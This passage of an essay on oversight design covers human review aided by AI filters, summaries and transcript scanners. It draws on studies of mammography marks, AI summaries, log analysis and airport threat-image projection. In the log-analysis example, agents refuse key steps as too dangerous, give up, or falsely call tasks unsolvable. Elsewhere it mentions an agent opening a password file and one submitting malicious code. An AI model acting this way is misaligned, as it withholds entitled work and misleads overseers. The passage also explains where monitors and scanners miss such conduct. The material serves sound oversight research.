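Marron and Harel (2026), in *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, compared people and models on an open task. They examined several videos of machines such as delivery drones and weeding robots, and asked ChatGPT 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to critique the same videos from an outside engineer's perspective. The models typically raised 10 to 20 points, including some that people had not noticed at first, but they sometimes missed points that people raised.

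Students watching an industrial robot fall over said it should have detected its own shaking and paused. A model's explanation was more precise: the robot had tried to do two incompatible tasks at once. But the models sampled videos only at fixed intervals, such as once a second, so they missed some brief events. They caught these events when someone told them to look more closely at particular moments, but that helps little if nobody knows which moments matter.

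Marron and Harel considered all the models' points relevant and none outright wrong, a much better record than o3's, but a point can be relevant without revealing a real fault. The comparison was small and informal, so it can't establish whether people or models notice more. It does suggest one open request is not enough, because the models raised further points when they examined the same video again with detailed guidelines.

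Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that benchmark designers cannot anticipate every exploit. They still want analysts to move away from open-ended questions such as "did the agent cheat?" and define a target first. This makes results easier to check. But their own list of problems began with a close reading of hundreds of logs, which gave them a chance to notice things before they had defined any targets.

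### Why a surprise score is a poor measure

A team that asks AI for surprises needs some way to tell whether it is getting useful ones. Researchers who build recommender systems have a similar problem, because a film service that suggests only obvious films is accurate but not very helpful. They usually call a recommendation serendipitous if it is both relevant and unexpected. Definitions vary, but a common type of formula is

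serendipity = |(R \ E) ∩ U| / |R|

R is the set of recommended items, and E is the set that an obvious method would have recommended, such as the most popular films, so R \ E is the set of unexpected recommendations. U is the set of items the user finds useful, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. If a service recommends ten films, six are on the popularity list and the user finds one of the other four useful, the score is 1/10.

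An audit team could score its filter the same way. If the filter sends the auditor ten payments, six of which the usual rules would have picked, and the auditor marks one of the other four as a useful surprise, the score is again 10%.

An auditor's rating is much weaker evidence of a good recommendation than a film viewer's. If someone enjoys an unexpected film, the recommendation was a good one. But an auditor may find a supplier's odd name interesting and a monthly cleaning bill boring, even though only the cleaning bill is fraudulent. The physicians who read altered radiology reports were much more likely to notice a stray television quote than a misplaced eye examination. A filter trained on such readers' ratings would get better at finding what stands out to them, such as television quotes.

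The score also gives a harmless oddity the same weight as a million-pound fraud, and it leaves out every record the filter rejected. To measure risk detection, a team would have to investigate the surprises, count those that turned out to be real problems, weight them by the harm they could do, and check a random sample of the rejected records for problems the filter missed.

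## Dividing the reading between people and machines

A team that needs an AI filter can still choose when reviewers see its output, in what form, and what they read without the filter. Psychologists have tested some of these choices, mostly on untrained volunteers looking at images, and airports have long planted test items for their baggage screeners. The other ideas below are current practice or proposals.

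### Searching first and seeing the marks second

US regulators have required doctors to examine a mammogram before seeing a computer's marks on it. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Melina Kunar tested whether this order helps. Twenty students searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two ways. In one, the marks were on the screen from the start. In the other, the students answered first, then saw the marks and could change their answer. Cancers appeared in 100 of the images. The marks were right for 60 of them, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20.

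People missed 21% of the cancers when they searched first and 29% when they saw the marks from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Searching first helped mainly on images with the mark in the wrong place. The order made no significant difference on cancers with no mark, which most resemble an anomaly that no query covers. On correctly marked cancers, people missed more when they searched first (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

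Some of the gain may not have been real detection. The students said only whether there was a cancer, not where, so a student who had missed the cancer could see a mark elsewhere, switch to "yes" and be counted as having found it. They spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and only 0.52 on the second, so Kunar thinks they trusted the mark and did not search again. But switching can't easily explain the whole gain, because it should also have produced more false alarms.

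Missing correctly marked targets matters more as tools improve. If a tool marks 90% of cancers correctly and people miss five percentage points more of those, the overall miss rate rises by 4.5 points. To make up for it, people would have to find 45 points more of the 10% that the tool didn't mark correctly.

In another experiment, the students could choose whether to see the marks after their first answer. They chose to see them for only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer, which suggests that people are poor judges of when they need help. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

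In document review, the first reading takes most of the time. If a contract takes 20 minutes to read, an auditor who reads it before seeing the highlights spends most of that time on text she would otherwise have skipped. A team has time to do this for some of its records but not all.

### Graded marks

Most marks are yes-or-no. A payment that scores just above the threshold gets the same flag as one that is almost certainly fraudulent, and a payment just below it gets none. A graded mark shows the score itself, for example as a deeper or paler colour.

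Laboratory experiments with up to 15 volunteers each have compared graded marks with all-or-nothing flags. People looked for a target among six patches of coloured dots, with help from a simulated aid that had its own evidence about each patch. Their judgements were slightly better when the aid ringed every patch in a colour that showed its score than when it ringed only the patches above a threshold. Response times did not differ significantly. The advantage of graded colours was similar whether half of the displays contained a target or only a tenth did. Grading only the marks above the threshold worked nearly as well as grading every patch, so a tool would not have to show a score for every passage of a contract.

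Graded marks would probably help less with unprompted discovery. A deception score estimates how likely deception is, so an honest agent that opened a file of passwords would score close to zero. A reviewer might find that score more reassuring than no mark. Low scores may have reassured readers in this way in the British mammography test with faulty marks.

### Warnings

Warning people about a tool's mistakes takes seconds, but the benefits are limited. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments, each with 40 untrained people. In each experiment, half read that the tool's marks were very helpful and the other half read a warning.

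A mild warning that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly had no detectable effect. The strong warning told people that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, and did no worse when it was in the right place. When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. It did not significantly help people find unmarked cancers in either case.

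The strong warning looks better partly because the comparison group was told to use the marks. The statistical evidence for fewer misses was also weak, and even people told to ignore the marks kept responding to them. A team that wants reviewers to read something without the filter's influence would do better to hide the marks than to warn about them.

### Where to put the summary

Shopping sites such as Amazon often put an AI summary above the customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters. They asked 278 people to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on a five-point scale. Participants saw the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product at each stage. The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries to make positive and negative versions, so the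 summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

The summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by an average of about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either position. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. An auditor who says she relied on the documents and only glanced at the summary may therefore be mistaken, even if she is sincere.

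The edited summaries were more one-sided than real ones, and Wang and colleagues measured opinions of products, not whether people noticed anything odd in the reviews. The reviews were short enough to read in a minute or two. Having an auditor read a 60-page contract before its summary would keep the summary from shaping the auditor's first impression, but would also remove most of the time the summary saves.

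Reading the summary last has its own risk. The people who watched a video of a road accident often adopted a wrong detail from a summary they read a day or two later. A reviewer could protect herself by writing down what she noticed before opening the summary. Neither experiment tested this, but it takes only a few minutes.

### Reading transcripts before building a scanner

AI safety researchers have begun to recommend a fixed place for human reading. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a procedure based on practice at AISI, METR and other organisations:

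1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the transcripts in a database.
3. Explore them, including by reading some of them.
4. Turn the general question into one with signals that a scanner can detect.
5. Build the scanner.
6. Check its results against people's labels.
7. Use the results.

They note that researchers are often tempted to rush or skip the reading in step 3. They suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. They also suggest choosing some transcripts at random and others because they look odd from the outside, such as when an agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps or solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

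In one worked example, agents scored surprisingly badly on a cybersecurity test. People read some of the low-scoring transcripts and saw that agents were declining key steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of these refusals, so the researchers built a scanner based on a language model. Its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time. When the researchers reviewed the results, they still noticed some agents avoiding the work by calling the task unsolvable, so they widened the scanner's definition of a refusal.

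People therefore came up with the query by reading, and later corrected it by reading more. But from step 4 onwards, most of the reading is meant to answer a question the team has already chosen. If a new kind of misbehaviour appears in next month's transcripts, a team that goes straight to its existing scanner may never see it. Repeating step 3 for each new batch would give people another chance to notice it.

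Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. They recommend reading transcripts first, but they don't compare teams that do this with teams that don't, or say how long it takes. They labelled a quarter of their own data by hand to check one scanner.

### Linking every label to its source

Reading samples becomes harder when a single run is very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI tool that turns one long run into a timeline. The timeline shows what the agent was doing at each point, how much text it generated, when it started helper agents and when a person intervened. A reviewer can trace each label back to the passage it is based on.

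They tried it on an agent that wrote a machine-learning paper and generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person roughly 650 hours to read. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs as one of ten research activities or as "other". A reviewer who spent a minute on each label could check all 580 in about ten hours.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that tools for analysing transcripts risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". The analyst chooses the judging model, the rubric, how much text to label at a time and the statistics, and different reasonable choices can lead to different findings. The judging model also produces more text to interpret, can sound overconfident and makes mistakes that are hard to check. A manager who once knew that nobody had read the transcripts might now have a chart showing that 2% of them contain deception, with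 no practical way to check whether that is true.

Links to the source largely solve this for claims that something happened, because anyone can open the passage. They help much less with claims that something did not happen. In the example, only two of the 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses, and none as designing an analysis. The agent may have done little of either, but each output could have only one label, which could have hidden some of this work. The researchers therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence.

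They also noticed this gap because both activities were on the list. An unnecessary look at a password file during a bug fix would probably get the correct label "debugging", and nobody would have a reason to follow the link.

The judging model labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. This measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. The paper demonstrates the tool on one run, and doesn't compare the model's labels with human labels or test whether reviewers who use the tool find more problems.

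### Planted test items

Airports measure what their screeners notice by adding fake threats to real work. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners flag a suspected item, they immediately learn whether it was planted. The feedback and the more frequent threats should make screeners less likely to miss rare targets.

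Planted threat images also measure how well each screener detects threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). About 100 images per screener gave a minimally reliable score, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Scores also predicted which screeners would catch testers trying to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

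The airport planted an image in 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 planted images. An auditor who reads 20 contracts a day would need more than eight months to read that many. A team could instead pool its reviewers' results. It would learn little about any one person, but it could find out whether people notice less when the filter's highlights are on.

Planted items have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. Their ratings indicated that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats. Similarly, reviewers might learn to spot a planted false invoice by its odd formatting.

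A more basic limit is that somebody has to think of each item. The airport's two libraries had about 1,000 images each, more than half of them bombs, and each object appeared from four angles. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a library that represents the items screeners have to detect, but no library can represent an unknown risk. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* explains that screeners also learn to recognise threats by comparing what they see with objects stored in memory. A high score therefore shows that a screener can recognise known kinds of threat, but gives little evidence of how they would respond to an object unlike any in training.

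An oversight team could come closer to testing unprompted discovery by planting something it has never mentioned to reviewers, as researchers did when they put a misplaced eye examination in radiology reports. Each surprise works only once, because reviewers look for it afterwards. The team could also plant items in the raw records, before the filter processes them. Suppose it plants ten items, six reach the reviewers, four survive in the summaries and one reviewer reports one. The team then knows where it is losing them. It would need to keep a list of the planted items and remove them all before anyone relied on the records.

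### Reading time, different queries and outside tips

Protected reading time means hours that managers can't reassign, in which reviewers read raw records without a query. The proposal has indirect support. Wu adopted it, at 30 minutes a week, after finding silent failures by reading this way, but one person's experience with a small system is not a controlled test. Random samples of records that the filter rejected would be good material, along with some ordinary records it passed on, because reviewers also need to know what is normal.

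If five reviewers each spend two hours a week (5% of a 40-hour week) reading records, and each record takes ten minutes, they read about 2,900 records in 48 weeks. If all of these are chosen at random, the team has about a 76% chance of drawing at least one example of a problem that occurs in 0.05% of records. If reviewers notice 60% of the examples they see, the chance that they discover the problem is about 58%. Asking reviewers to note anything that surprised them, instead of ticking a box for each record, should make it harder to read without paying attention.

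Another proposal is to give reviewers different queries. Suppose three people each have time to read 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and each notices 30% of the anomalies in the transcripts they read. If all three read the same 100, an anomaly unrelated to the query has about a 6.6% chance of discovery. If they use three unrelated queries, the chance is about 8.7%. The gain is small because fewer people read each transcript. It is larger for an anomaly that one query always ranks at the bottom. If all three use that query, they will never find the anomaly, but if only one does, the chance of discovery is still about 6%.

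Two people reading the same record are more likely to catch a problem than one. Kunar cites research in which pairs of readers missed fewer cancers than single readers, but adding a second reader doubles the hours spent on each image. A team might therefore give reviewers different queries for routine work and have two people read its most sensitive records.

Outside tips avoid the filter. They uncovered more frauds in the fraud examiners' survey than any other method, and an outside maintainer recognised the malicious code that AISI's agent had submitted. An oversight team could publish a contact address for people affected by the agents or companies it reviews, though somebody would have to spend time on mistaken and malicious reports. If the team sorts these reports with the same filter as everything else, the filter could rank an unusual one low, and managers might see it too late, as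 happened with the FBI memo about flight schools. To prevent this, one named person could read every tip in full, with permission to open any raw record it mentions.
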